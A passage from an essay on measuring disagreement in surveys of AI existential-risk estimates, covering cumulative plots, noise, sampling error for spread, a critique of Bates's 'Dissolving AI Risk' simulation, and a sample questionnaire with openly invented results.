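Two groups can have the same median, quartiles, lowest answer and highest answer and still look quite different. Compare our ten people with a second group who answer 0.1%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 30%, 30%, 30% and 90%. All five of those figures are identical. A cumulative plot shows, for each probability along the bottom, the share of people who gave that answer or a lower one:

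| Answered at or below | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Second group | 10% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 90% | 90% | 100% |

The first group's curve climbs fairly steadily, while the second group's jumps by 30 percentage points at 2%, rises slowly, and jumps by another 30 at 30%. The curve is steep where estimates cluster and flat where there are gaps, so readers can see two camps in the second group that the median and range don't show. They can also find the median, where the curve crosses 50%, and the share of people above any threshold.

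Histograms and cumulative plots can both show clusters, but a histogram's shape depends on where the analyst puts the edges of the bars. A cumulative plot avoids this problem, though the analyst still has to choose a scale for the horizontal axis. A log-odds scale is usually better for risk estimates, because a linear scale squeezes all answers from 0.1% to 5% against the left-hand side. Answers of 0% and 100% don't fit on a log-odds scale, so the analyst should mark them separately at the edges of the plot.

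People tend to give round numbers, so a cumulative curve of their estimates jumps at 1%, 5%, 10% and 50% even if their beliefs are spread smoothly between those values. A jump at 10% alone is therefore weak evidence of a cluster of respondents with similar views, while a steep climb across 5%, 8%, 10% and 15% followed by a long flat stretch is much better evidence. Drawing a separate curve for each employer or profession would then show whether the clusters correspond to either.

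### Beliefs, readings and noise

Some of the spread in any survey has nothing to do with beliefs about AI. People read the question differently, and the same person may give a different answer on another day. If these influences are unrelated to one another and to people's beliefs, their variances add up:

**observed variance = variance of beliefs + variance from different readings + variance from noise**

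To measure the noise, the organiser has to ask the same people the same question again. Suppose the ten respondents answer a second time after three weeks and give, in the same order, 1%, 1%, 5%, 2%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 40%, 50% and 90%. The average squared difference between a person's two answers is 34.4. Both answers contain noise, so the variance of the noise in a single answer is half of that, 17.2. The variance of the original answers is 28.6² ≈ 818, so noise accounts for about 2% of it.

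The same calculation in log-odds gives 7%, mostly because the lowest respondent moved from 0.1% to 1%. That change is less than one percentage point, but it is a tenfold increase in the odds. People may find it hard to reproduce very small probabilities, which is another reason to be cautious with log-odds.

If the second round comes a day after the first, people remember their answers and the noise looks too small. After a year, they may have changed their minds because they learned something, and that change would look like noise. A few weeks is a reasonable compromise, provided no major AI news breaks in between. Kauk repeated the question to language models and found that stable differences between models and settings made up 54% of the variance of single answers, but nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for people's estimates of AI risk. The noise might be large for people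 like the respondent to the 2021 staff survey whose answers depended on mood.

The organiser could estimate how much of the spread comes from people reading the question differently by randomising the wording, as AI Impacts does. Half the panel would see only "existential catastrophe", and the other half would see a version that spells out which futures count. The difference between the two variances gives a rough estimate of how much the different readings added. If the standard deviation is 28.6 points with the vague wording and 25 with the precise one, the variance falls from 818 to 625, so different readings account for about 24% of the original variance. This comparison works best if the two groups have similar means, because a group with a lower mean usually has a smaller standard deviation regardless of wording.

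A method that needs fewer people is to ask each person to divide 100% among several specific outcomes, and then to say which of those they would call an existential catastrophe. The analyst can add up each person's total twice, once using their own definition and once using a common one, so each respondent serves as their own comparison. Careful wording alone won't remove confusion over definitions. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's study was still confused about how it had defined several outcomes, and thought that one criterion on a list was much harder to meet than the rest.

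### How well fifty people can measure a spread

Organisers often report a confidence interval for the mean but rarely for the spread. For bell-shaped answers, the standard error of a standard deviation is roughly the standard deviation divided by √(2*n*), which is 10% of the standard deviation with 50 respondents. The standard error is usually larger when answers are lopsided. If 50 people answered in the same proportions as our ten, their standard deviation of 28.6 points would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22 to 35 points.

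The quartiles are no more precise. In a random sample of 50, the lower quartile can easily fall anywhere between the 13th and 37th percentiles of the wider population. For a population with answers like our ten, the lower quartile could be anywhere from 1% to 5%, and the upper quartile anywhere from 20% to 60%.

Estimates from 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security had a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points. Assuming a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation is about 20 to 29 points. The standard deviation for AI researchers in 2023 was 23.0, which falls inside that interval, so we can't say which population's estimates are more spread out in percentage points.

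Comparing the spread of two small groups is harder still. With 50 people in each, one standard deviation has to be about a third larger than the other for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The experiment with vague and precise wordings would need more than 400 people for each wording to reliably detect a drop in standard deviation from 28.6 to 25.

An analyst who doesn't want to assume a bell shape can use a bootstrap. She draws 50 answers at random from the 50 she has, putting each one back before drawing the next, and calculates the spread of the new set. After she repeats this several thousand times, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate 95% interval for the spread. The method works for any of the measures above, but it can't account for kinds of people who never answered the survey.

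### Can disagreement stand in for uncertainty?

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), a well-known essay by Alex Bates, treats the spread of survey answers as uncertainty about the risk itself. Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, argues that the AI safety community greatly overestimates the danger from AI systems that escape human control. The essay won a third prize of $25,000, though the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

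Following Carlsmith, Bates broke the catastrophe down into six steps that must all happen. He asked 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum how likely each step was, assuming the previous ones had happened. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. He then created 5,000 imaginary respondents. For each one, he took the first answer from a randomly chosen real person, the second from another, and so on, and multiplied the six. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method in 2018 to explain why we see no alien civilisations.

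About half of the imaginary respondents had a total risk below 3%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponded to 1.6%. These figures are low because each total is a product of probabilities, so one low answer reduces it sharply and no high answer can offset that. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, so the total can't exceed 1.3% whatever the sixth answer is. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

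Critics pointed out that most of the imaginary respondents hold views that no real person holds. One gave the example of Aida, who answers 10% at each of six steps, and Bjorn, who answers 99%. Multiplying the answers gives one in a million for Aida and 94% for Bjorn, so the mean is 47%. If each imaginary respondent instead takes every answer at random from Aida or Bjorn, the mean falls to 2.6%, because only one in 64 takes all six from Bjorn. Real people are less extreme, but someone who is pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the next.

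Bates agreed that this was the biggest limitation of the essay. When he multiplied each real respondent's own six answers, the mean was 17.3%, compared with 9.6% for the imaginary respondents. Mixing people's answers had therefore lowered the mean by almost half. The geometric mean of odds fell less, from 2.3% to 1.6%.

If we read the simulation as Bates does, the probability of catastrophe is the ordinary mean of his distribution, 9.6%. It can't be 1.6%, because he found a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%, and those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35 ≈ 2.7% to the total. Someone can consistently believe that the risk is probably below 3% and that the overall chance of catastrophe is nearly 10%, because the less likely high-risk worlds raise the mean.

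The 1.6% also depends on a few very low answers. When a commenter asked about outliers, Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, and the figure rose to about 7%. Others objected to multiplying at all. If humanity survives only when six safeguards all work, and people give each about a 60% chance, the same method will produce many worlds in which survival is very unlikely. The skew towards safety comes partly from treating catastrophe, rather than survival, as the outcome that requires every condition to hold.

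More seriously, the simulation measures disagreement between respondents, but Bates interprets it as uncertainty about which kind of world we live in. If all 42 respondents had given identical answers and said they were very unsure of them, every imaginary respondent would have had the same total, and the method would have shown no uncertainty. A commenter made a related point with two people who both say 50% but differ much as Ana and Ben do. One thinks our survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. The other thinks AI is equally likely to be easy to control, with a 99% chance of survival, or hard to control, with a 1% chance. Only the second person believes there are safe and dangerous worlds to distinguish, but Bates would have recorded the same answer for both.

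Asking about separate steps is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Bates compared the 14 respondents who considered themselves experts with the rest and found only one large difference. Non-experts gave humanity about an even chance of stopping an AI system that was trying to take over, while experts gave it about a one in four chance. Asking only for the total would have missed this difference, which gives the two groups something specific to argue about.

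### A short questionnaire and a results table

The following questions would take about ten minutes, and cover all five measures from the first section.

1. Assume that no other disaster ends civilisation first. Using your own reasoning, without adjusting for other people's opinions, divide 100% among four outcomes by 2100:
   - AI causes human extinction.
   - People survive but permanently lose control of their future, against their will, to AI systems or to a few people using them.
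   - People willingly and permanently hand control to AI successors.
   - None of these happens.
2. In 2030 you will have seen several more years of AI research. What total will you then give to the first two outcomes? Name one figure that your 2030 answer has a 10% chance of being below, and another that it has a 90% chance of being below.
3. By what year is it 10%, 50% and 90% likely that AI can do every job better and more cheaply than people? You may answer "never".
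4. Divide 100% among five long-run effects of AI on humanity: extremely good, good, neutral, bad and extremely bad.
5. What will the other respondents' median total be for the first two outcomes in question 1?
6. What would your own total become if you took other people's opinions into account, and whose opinions would you consider?

Respondents should write numbers in a blank box, with as many decimals as they like. Anyone whose total in question 1 is 50% should get a follow-up question asking whether they mean even chances or have no idea. The organiser can randomise the order of the outcomes and ask a random third of the panel question 1 again three weeks later.

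If our ten people had answered this questionnaire, the main results might look like this. The figures for individual uncertainty, optimism and predicted opinion are also invented:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Level | Mean 22.3%, median 7.5% |
| Disagreement | Middle half 2–30%; 10th to 90th percentile 0.55–75%; 9 of 10 people at 1% or more, 5 at 10% or more, 2 at 50% or more |
| Individual uncertainty | Median width of a person's own 10th-to-90th-percentile range for 2030: 16 points (middle half 2–35 points) |
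| Optimism | Mean score +0.3 on a scale from −2 to +2 (middle half −0.2 to +1.1); 7 of 10 people above zero |
| Predicted opinion | Median guess 12%, compared with an actual median of 7.5% |
| Noise | Standard deviation of 4 points between one person's repeated answers |

The organiser should publish a cumulative plot next to the table, along with the number of people invited and, if it is safe, every answer with the names removed. The individual answers might show that one of the two people at 5% expects their estimate in 2030 to be between 4% and 6%, while the other expects theirs to be anywhere from 0% to 15%.

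Separate lines also let readers make comparisons that they can't make from a median. Here, the 10th-to-90th-percentile range across the group is about 74 points wide, while a typical person's own range for 2030 is 16 points wide. Most of these people don't expect the next few years of research to change their estimates nearly enough to close the gap between the highest and lowest.
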